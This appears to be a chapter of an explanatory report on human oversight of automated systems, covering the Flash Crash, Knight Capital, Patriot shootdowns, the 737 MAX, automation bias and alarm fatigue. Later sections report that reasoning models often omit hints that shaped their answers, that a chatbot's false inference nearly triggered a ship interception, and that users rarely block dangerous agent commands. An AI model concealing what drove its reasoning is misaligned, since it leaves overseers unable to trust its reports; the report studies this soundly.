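The alarm may still sound with the operator at the desk, but an accident is ten times as likely as the plant's paperwork indicates. To get back to one accident in 10,000 years, the owner needs a trip that fails one time in 1,000, or a further automatic safeguard that fails one time in ten.

Between those two cases, the slowest responses matter. With the 90-second budget from the table, 21% of responses are late even if every crew eventually does the right thing. The accident rate is then at least one every 4,800 years or so, and the designer cannot claim the usual one-in-ten failure probability for the operator. With 120 seconds, 8% are late, so all other mistakes can add only two percentage points before the total exceeds 10%.

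Multiplying also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the alarm and the trip share a pressure sensor, which accounts for half of the trip's failures. When the sensor fails, the trip does not act and the alarm does not sound. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards. The accident rate becomes about one every 1,800 years, so most of the operator's apparent contribution disappears.

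### The Flash Crash and the five-second pause

Financial markets provide some of the best-documented cases of automation acting faster than people can respond, because exchanges record every trade. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. A fund manager had set an algorithm to sell E-Mini futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. The algorithm aimed for a fixed share of recent trading volume regardless of price, so it sold faster as trading increased.

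FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press account of the official findings, describes the sequence of events. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts. Longer-term investors as a whole sold about 80,000 and bought 50,000. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers came back, and the price began to recover. The algorithm kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

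The five-second pause helped because it interrupted the chain of sales that triggered more sales, and let traders and their programs place, change or withdraw orders. It was too short for anyone to work out why the market was falling. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the pause with the rally that followed. CME had an interest in that conclusion, and nobody can know whether the market would have rallied without the pause. But the regulators' advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, although members warned that five seconds might be too short if major news were driving the fall.

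The pause covered only the futures market. Individual shares went through a separate crisis at about the same time, and some traded for as little as a penny.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

More time might not have saved Knight Capital, a US broker that lost over $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled.

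Knight was updating its order router, the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. The update reused an old software switch, which on the eighth server still activated a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had originally used a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was complete, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the counter. When the market opened, the server started sending orders and didn't stop. Trying to fill 212 customer orders, it made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, which eventually cost Knight roughly $10 million per minute.

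From 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the abandoned function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Soon after trading opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. The monitoring screen did not display the account's limit, lagged when trading was heavy, and could not block orders. The account also collected trades from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the trades were coming from.

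Staff tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. That activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

Knight's automation was opaque as well as fast, but nobody needed to understand the fault to stop the losses. Staff only needed to know that the firm was buying and selling far more than its customers had ordered, and to disconnect the router. The SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to do that. Staff who have permission to stop first and diagnose afterwards, as ONR's crane driver does, can skip most of the time needed to understand a fault before acting, but this works only where stopping is safe.

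### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries, which fire at aircraft and missiles from the ground, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the system needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

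On 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The device that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The Patriot battery lacked one set of identification codes, and much of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Patriot crew fired, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

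A minute gave this crew ample time to press a button, but not enough to find independent evidence that the computer was wrong. Their training had also taught them to react quickly and trust the computer.

Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Some days later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare the launchers, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F-18. The new safeguard gave the officer control over the launch, but the officer did not know, or forgot in the moment, that readying a launcher now meant firing it.

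The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, counted nine enemy missile engagements during a month in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft amount to only about one per 20,000 sorties, but they were two of just 11 Patriot engagements by US units. The two rates differ so much because friendly aircraft heavily outnumbered enemy missiles. Hawley (2007) records in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that earlier tests had revealed the misclassification problem, but the information never reached the crews' training.

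The Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success and recommended giving operators more control. Hawley is less confident that this is enough. An army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley thinks it unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably under those conditions. The Air Force's immediate response in 2003 went further than the Board's proposal by withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive before that approval can be given, so Hawley thinks the change took Patriot out of the fight. The pressure on human review has since spread from single launches to whole target lists. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a report that the US military struck 1,000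 targets on the first day of its war with Iran.

### What to do when a person is too slow

If the slowest human responses don't fit within the time budget, better training and clearer displays may close a small gap, but they won't close a large one like that in the Iberian blackout of April 2025, where the final collapse took seconds. The designer then has four choices, which can be combined.

One option is to fix limits in advance, so that people make the decision while they still have time to think. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. Its positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected limit would have acted almost at once. But whoever sets a limit has to guess the circumstances in which it will apply, and may make it so tight that it blocks legitimate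 business or so loose that it lets failures through. Patriot's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were also fixed in advance. The British inquiry found that they covered the many types available worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq, and were broad enough to include a Tornado coming in to land.

Slowing the process gives a person more time to act. A reactor with more cooling water heats up more slowly, and exchanges have extended the idea of the five-second pause. According to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, trading in S&P 500 futures now stops for two minutes outside US trading hours if the price moves more than 3.5% within an hour. Slowing a process also reduces output or convenience. An investor who urgently needs to sell cannot do so during a pause, and may sell something else in a market that is still open. Some processes, such as a missile's approach, cannot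 be slowed.

Making actions reversible gives people time to correct them afterwards. Exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the Flash Crash because the prices were absurd. But each cancellation takes a bargain away from someone who may have bought in good faith, and traders who don't know which trades will stand have a reason to stay out of the market. CME asked regulators for uniform rules, set in advance, on which trades to cancel.

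Being able to reverse an action is also of little use if nobody notices the error in time. Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, and an army board recommended reprimanding the officer in the F-18 case for not doing so. Hawley thought this unfair, since the board was judging with hindsight and the crew probably didn't know what they had fired at.

The last option is to give the machine final authority. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in service on F-16 fighters since 2014, continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. It acts without waiting for the pilot's approval, because the pilot may be unconscious or disoriented. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and the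 system pulled the F-16 out of its dive before the pilot had recovered. The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots.

Pilots can override the manoeuvre, but with only a second or two left, the override is of little use to a confused pilot and none to an unconscious one. In return for the protection, pilots accept that the aircraft may occasionally take over when they have the situation under control. To keep this rare, the designers made the system wait until an alert pilot would already have pulled up, which leaves it almost no room for error. The system also depends on its map, so it can't be relied on to avoid a radio mast or another aircraft. It does not protect a pilot during landing, because landing requires flying towards the ground.

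Final authority suits this job because the machine can predict a crash from physics and good data, and an unnecessary pull-up usually does little harm. The Patriot batteries' computers, by contrast, had to identify objects from ambiguous evidence, and misidentifying an aircraft killed the people on board.

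## Showing people what the automation is doing

A supervisor who can't tell what the machine is doing can make little use of time to act. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, but little information for judging the computer's classification. Designers therefore have to decide what to show people, and whether it would help them recognise a wrong output.

### What a supervisor needs to see

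SafeTeam Consortium's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from an EU-funded aviation project, describes three requirements for people and machines that work together. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's state and actions (observability), anticipate what it will do (predictability), and redirect it (directability). The report also describes a model by Jessie Chen and colleagues that matches displays to the parts of situation awareness: the machine's current actions and goals, the reasons for them, and the predicted outcomes, including how uncertain those predictions are.

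Combining the two gives five things to show, illustrated here with adaptive cruise control.

| The supervisor needs to know | What the car could show |
|---|---|
| What it is doing | The set speed, and an icon for the vehicle it is following |
| Why | "Slowing for merging truck" |
| What it will do next | The speed it is about to slow to |
| How sure it is | A warning that snow is blocking the radar |
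| How to redirect it | Which pedal or button cancels it or changes the gap |

The most important thing a driver notices on the display can be a missing icon. If the display shows no vehicle ahead and the driver can see one stopped in the lane, the car is probably not going to brake. If the car is travelling at 30 metres a second and needs 56 metres to stop, a driver who notices the missing icon 150 metres from the stopped vehicle has about 3.1 seconds to start braking, compared with 1.1 seconds for one who waits until the car fails to slow at 90 metres.

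*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 12 articles on automated systems and concludes that transparency is only a step towards oversight, because the supervisor also needs the authority and the means to intervene. One of those articles proposes that users should be able to find out why the system did one thing and not another, when it fails, when they can trust it, and how to correct it. A live display can't fully show when the system fails or when to trust it, so supervisors also need test results and training that cover its known failures.

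### Mode confusion

Many machines respond differently to the same input depending on their mode. In mode confusion, a person acts on a wrong belief about which mode the machine is in. The officer who fired at an F-18 by readying the Patriot launchers made this kind of mistake.

In January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Its autopilot could control a descent by angle or by vertical speed, and pilots set both with the same knob. French investigators could not establish the cause for certain, but thought it likely that the crew had wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees and entered "33" in vertical speed mode, which commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. At a typical approach speed, a 3.3-degree descent would have been less than 900 feet per minute.

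The display showed the mode, but the number looked almost the same in both modes. Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speed as four digits, such as "3300", so that it no longer resembled "3.3". A designer can also remove modes people rarely need, or give each its own control. Changes the machine makes by itself need the clearest signal, because the supervisor has done nothing to make them expect a change. For example, a driver may not notice that the steering assistance has switched itself off where the lane markings fade.

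### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots can check the mode of a function only if they know it exists. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which tended to raise the nose in some steep manoeuvres. To make the aircraft handle like its predecessors, Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Boeing did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manual.

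The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, vanes that measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft, but MCAS used only one at a time. According to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, this was allowed because the safety analysis had not classed MCAS as "hazardous".

On 29 October 2018, the captain's angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 was reading about 21 degrees too high. As the aircraft took off from Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall. Other alerts showed that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. When the crew raised the flaps, MCAS reacted to the same false reading by pushing the nose down. The captain raised it with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after he released the switch. He countered it more than 20 times and then handed over to the first officer, who used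 the switch less. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

One faulty sensor had caused all of this, but none of the alerts identified it. Boeing had meant an AOA DISAGREE message to warn that the two sensors' readings differed. A software error had disabled the message on aircraft without an optional display, including this one.

The same aircraft had behaved the same way on its previous flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew work out that they should cut power to the stabiliser motor, and they landed safely. Pilots could therefore solve the problem without knowing about MCAS, but this crew had help from someone who didn't have to fly the aircraft.

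Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise a wrong MCAS activation and start correcting it within about four seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result "catastrophic". MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time, so it moved it about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and could complete the full 2.5 in ten.

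The assumption also left out the other alerts. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that the pilots in the accidents had not responded as Boeing assumed. Boeing had tested the stabiliser's movement in a simulator, but without the failed sensor and the warnings it set off. The Daily Herald quoted the NTSB's Dana Schulze as saying that the actual scenario "never got evaluated in the simulator."

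Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the Lion Air crash, but knowing about it did not prevent a second crash. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crew cut power to the stabiliser motor, as Boeing's procedure required, and tried to move the stabiliser with the hand-turned wheel. With the engines still near take-off power, the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the wheel. They restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. US investigators thought the crew's failure to control the speed contributed to the crash.

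The US aviation regulator, FAA (2020), grouped the main faults in the design under five headings before it let the MAX fly again.

| Fault | Change |
|---|---|
| One bad sensor could trigger MCAS | The software compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree |
| MCAS could act again and again | It acts once each time the angle becomes too high |
| MCAS could overpower the pilots | Pilots can always counter it by pulling on the column |
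| The design relied on an unrealistic pilot response | Revised procedures, with simulator training |
| The AOA DISAGREE message was missing | Every aircraft displays it |

The first three of these changes affected what the automation could do, and only the last added anything to the display. That was the right emphasis, because a crew with several alarms sounding may not be able to use another message, however accurate. With only two sensors to compare, the software can detect that one is wrong but not which one, so it has to switch MCAS off. This is acceptable because MCAS is rarely needed, but a function that must keep working requires a third source of data.

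### Opacity by omission and opacity by nature

MCAS was opaque to pilots because Boeing, whose engineers knew how it worked, had not explained it to them. Pilots could have learned much of what they needed to know from a page in the manual and a working alert. Disclosing what the machine does fixes this kind of opacity and is usually inexpensive.

A learned model, such as a neural network that reads X-rays, is opaque because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can read the reason for a particular answer from those numbers. Its developer can disclose the training data, test results and known weaknesses, but explaining each answer still requires another method. For an image, the explanation is often a heat map of the areas that most influenced the result. A language model can generate a written explanation.

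An automated system can give a right answer with a wrong explanation of how it got there. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models' explanations by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but the experiment shows why a designer has to test whether explanations are faithful instead of assuming it.

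A single product can be opaque in both ways. A hospital might buy an X-ray model whose vendor has not said which patients it was tested on. The vendor could fix that by disclosing the information, but the model would still be opaque in the other way.

### Whether explanations help

A randomised study of 457 American clinicians, published in 2023, tested heat maps with an AI that was sometimes badly wrong. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI they were right 73% of the time. The researchers then showed them predictions from either a standard model or a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia because a patient was old.

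| AI shown to the clinicians | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heat maps for the biased model could highlight areas with no bearing on the diagnosis, which should have alerted the clinicians. But the heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points, a difference that could be due to chance. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites the study as evidence that image explanations did not significantly protect users from bad advice. The study can't rule out a modest benefit, and the clinicians were answering an online survey rather than treating patients. Still, a hospital could not rely on heat maps of this kind to catch a biased model.

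Other kinds of transparency have done better. SafeTeam Consortium cite a 2016 experiment in which operators directed unmanned vehicles with help from a software agent that recommended plans. Performance improved as the agent showed more of its reasoning and predictions, and the operators took no longer. They probably benefited because they could check the agent's reasons against what they knew about the mission. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but the clinician still has to decide whether those parts indicate pneumonia.

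A 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, supports this distinction. They gave 308 people answers from a language model, some right and some wrong. Explanations made people rely more on both, while links to sources reduced their reliance on wrong answers. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review found that showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence had no significant effect on average.

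Confidence displays can still work if the confidence they show is accurate. Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated how often language models were right, and that longer explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

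The benefit comes from directing the reviewer's attention to likely errors. In the earlier example, with a catch rate of 40% and a false override rate of 3%, reviewing all 1,000 cases raised the number of errors from 50 to 58.5. Suppose the AI marks 100 cases as uncertain, including 35 of its 50 errors. A reviewer who checks only those cases corrects 14 errors and adds about two, leaving about 38. If the AI instead marks 100 cases at random, they contain about five errors. The reviewer then corrects about two and adds about three, leaving about 51, slightly more than without review.

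Even with the good display, 15 errors remain that the AI made with confidence, and a biased model could make most of its errors with confidence. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe another approach, in which the system withholds some of its recommendations so that clinicians are less inclined to follow them automatically. This approach depends on choosing the right recommendations to withhold.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

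An explanation, or even a confidence score, can disappear before the output reaches the person who has to decide. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board, CNN reported that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

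The report came from an analyst in a special operations command who had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related, according to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026). The analyst missed the error and used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.

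The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that commanders received a document "formatted like any other". They could not tell that a chatbot had identified the cargo, or distinguish the contents of the intercepted signals from the chatbot's inferences. The conventional format implied that an analyst had weighed the evidence. The chatbot's reasoning was already opaque, and the document also omitted how the analyst had reached the conclusion. A line explaining this would have given commanders a reason to check the conclusion.

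Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and the intelligence behind it. They found that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Human review caught the error, but only after the military had launched aircraft.

CNN based the story on four anonymous sources and could not determine what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon declined to discuss the case but told a Spanish news agency that it was committed to rigorous verification of intelligence (Europa Press, *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia*, 2026). CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no common standard for catching them.

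ODNI's *ICD 203*, the US intelligence agencies' standard for analysis, already called for analysts to disclose the sources and methods behind their judgments. In December 2024 the agencies also adopted a standard for citing AI-generated material, according to Federal News Network. It isn't publicly known whether the newer standard covered this report. A label would have helped only if someone then checked the cargo, because "prepared with AI" would also apply to thousands of accurate reports.

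### Evidence independent of the machine's account

With both the biased X-ray model and the ship's supposed cargo, a supervisor needs some evidence about the world that does not come from the machine they are checking. Asking the chatbot to explain its conclusion could have produced a more persuasive false report, whereas checking the manifest and the original intercepts could have shown that the report was wrong. Similarly, the heart clinic's software works from measurements, so a cardiologist who looks at the ultrasound images may notice that someone measured the wrong place.

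Evidence is independent only if the same fault can't corrupt both sources. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong in 5% of cases, and a second source is wrong in 10%. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 0.5% of cases, so comparing them exposes nine in ten of the AI's errors. But suppose half of the AI's errors come from bad data that also makes the second source wrong. If the second source is still wrong on one in ten of the AI's other errors, both are wrong in 2.75% of cases, and comparing them exposes fewer than half of the AI's errors. For this reason, a second AI model trained on similar data may add little. Identical sensors can also fail together, as when ice blocked the airspeed probes on Air France flight 447 in 2009.

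If the two sources' errors are unrelated, they disagree in 14% of cases, and the AI is right in about two thirds of those cases. A supervisor who always sided with the second source would therefore do more harm than good. A disagreement should prompt a further check, or a safe pause if one is available.

Checks like these take time and money, so nobody can check every output against the raw evidence. They are most worthwhile before an action that is dangerous and hard to reverse, such as boarding another country's ship. When a person doesn't have time to compare sources, the machine has to do it, as the 737 MAX now does with its two sensors. The pilots then need to see when the sensors disagree and have other instruments to fly by.

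## Helping people notice when the automation is wrong

Evidence that a machine is wrong helps only if somebody looks at it, recognises the problem and trusts their own judgement enough to act. People become less attentive during long periods of monitoring, miss targets more often when the targets are rare, and substitute the advice of a usually correct machine for their own judgement. These problems call for different remedies, so a designer needs to know which of them a job involves.

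### Attention falls during long monitoring

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* describes the test he devised. For two hours, people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps and responded whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. Their attention declined after about 30 minutes.

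Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call this decline in vigilance one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, though researchers still disagree about its cause. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, distinguish two possible causes. The watcher may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or may start to demand stronger evidence before responding. A clearer signal or a rest should help with the first. In the second case, the watcher half-notices the signal but doesn't report it, so making it quick and blame-free to report doubtful cases may help.

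### Rare targets are easier to miss

Mackworth's observers had to notice each signal at once or miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a mammogram or an X-ray of a suitcase stays on the screen until the person moves on. People still miss rare targets in such images. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. In North American breast screening, only three or four women in 1,000 have cancer.

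Searchers who rarely find anything look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains. They also raise fewer false alarms. These changes can appear in the first few minutes of a shift, so they differ from fading attention. The same changes can affect trained radiologists and airport screeners.

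The same effect could mislead a designer who tests reviewers on cases with unusually many AI errors. Suppose reviewers miss 7% of errors in a test where the AI is wrong half the time. In use, the AI is wrong in 10 of every 1,000 cases. The designer expects reviewers to miss 0.7 of these errors, but if their miss rate rises to 30%, they will miss three. A better AI still leaves fewer errors overall, but reviewers catch a smaller share of the AI's errors than the test suggested.

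### Advice displaces judgement

In a 2023 experiment on automation bias, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023). Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

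| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns reflects any help from right suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones, and 30% is a far higher error rate than a hospital would accept. So the experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experienced readers, but not how often they do in practice. Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small study of brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 23% of readings unremarkable, down from 63%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

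Automation can mislead people by failing to flag a problem as much as by giving wrong advice. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Eye-tracking showed that readers looked at those cancers less often and for less time with the prompts, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

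People also defer to other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

### Doctors and a failing heart-sound AI

Dratsch's radiologists faced a steady rate of errors. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI getting worse. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. They were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

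The researchers had edited the AI's recommendations so that its accuracy fell with each block of ten recordings, until it was wrong every time in the last block. In that block, the sound wave shown on the screen also came from a different recording, as a further clue that something had gone wrong.

Half the participants saw the recommendation first. The other half had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answers. Their first answers measured their unaided accuracy, which did not decline significantly during the experiment.

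| Block | AI accuracy | AI errors in ten recordings | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 missed abnormality | Above 60%, but below unaided accuracy |
| 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 missed abnormalities | Above 50%, but below unaided accuracy |
| 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 missed abnormalities | 58.3%, also below unaided accuracy |

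In the first block, the participants did worse than the AI would have done alone. From the second block on, they corrected some of its errors, but they would have done better without the AI. In the last block, disagreeing with the AI every time would have scored 100%, and tossing a coin about 50%.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

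Deciding first did not help participants, who scored 52.1% in the last block, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their first answers were as accurate as before, so they must have given up correct answers after seeing wrong advice. Their confidence in those first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led them to doubt themselves rather than the AI. With 24 people in each group, the study is stronger evidence that deciding first failed to protect participants than that it harmed them.

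Half the recordings in every block were abnormal and there were only 40 of them, so rare targets and long monitoring cannot explain much of the result. Deference to the AI is therefore the most likely cause.

The researchers list several limits. More than a third of the participants were still students, and all of them worked in a quiet laboratory, without a patient to examine or other clinical information. The AI's accuracy fell quickly and always in the same order, so the order may have affected the results. The mismatched pictures make it impossible to tell what caused the low scores in the last block. Real malfunctions may be subtler or come and go, and Schlicker and colleagues expect tiredness and time pressure to make them harder to notice.

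The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) concludes from such evidence that when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation using it should treat it as if it were acting autonomously. A safety calculation should therefore assume that people catch almost none of the system's errors until someone has measured a higher rate.

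### Why people learn to ignore alarms

An alarm can be accurate by the usual measures and still be wrong nearly every time it sounds. Suppose one case in 1,000 is dangerous, and the alarm sounds for 99% of dangerous cases and stays silent for 95% of safe ones. In 100,000 cases:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous cases | 99 | 1 |
| 99,900 safe cases | 4,995 | 94,905 |

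Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms are real, or about one in 51. In general:

share of alarms that are real = (share of cases that are dangerous × detection rate) ÷ share of all cases that set off the alarm

A person who dismisses every alarm from this system will be right 50 times out of 51 and get back to work sooner. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, staff spend more than four hours checking alarms to find one real danger. Ignoring alarms soon becomes a habit, and nothing discourages it until a real alarm sounds.

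Making the alarm more sensitive does almost nothing to solve this. Even if it detected every danger, only one alarm in 51 would be real. Reducing false alarms helps far more. Suppose the designer raises the threshold so that the alarm sounds for only 0.5% of safe cases but detects 90% of dangers instead of 99%. About one alarm in 6.5 is then real. If staff check all of those alarms, they find 90 dangers in 100, compared with about 50 if they had checked only half of the original alarms.

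Hospitals have had this problem with a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers who checked the program against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false, Sánchez reports. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed the program before any independent researchers evaluated it.

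Industry limits how many alarms an operator should receive. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021) compares the international standard IEC 62682 with EEMUA 191, a guide for plant operators. Both set a limit of about one alarm every ten minutes in normal running. After a major upset, an operator should get fewer than ten in the first ten minutes. Engineers call more than ten alarms in ten minutes an alarm flood, which lasts until the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The alarm in the first example would reach the normal limit on its own if the system checked a case every 30 seconds.

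Alarms at the Esso gas plant in Longford, Australia, far exceeded these rates before explosions there in September 1998 killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. According to HPOG, a human-factors group for the oil and gas industry, operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them. One alarm every ten minutes would be 144 a day. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that during an earlier incident, the plant's own investigators had counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute.

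A plant can meet limits on the number of alarms by silencing useful ones, so a low count does not prove that the alarm system is good. IChemE defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. A designer can start by removing any alarm for which nobody can name the required action.

### Approval fatigue

Requests for permission from AI agents wear people down in much the same way. Programmers approve 97% of the permission prompts from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they are willing to disagree when a question seems worth their attention.

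Anthropic therefore tested directly whether people would refuse a dangerous command. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects.

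In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. Other users turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for instance because it showed a command that ran a script but not what the script would do to the user's files.

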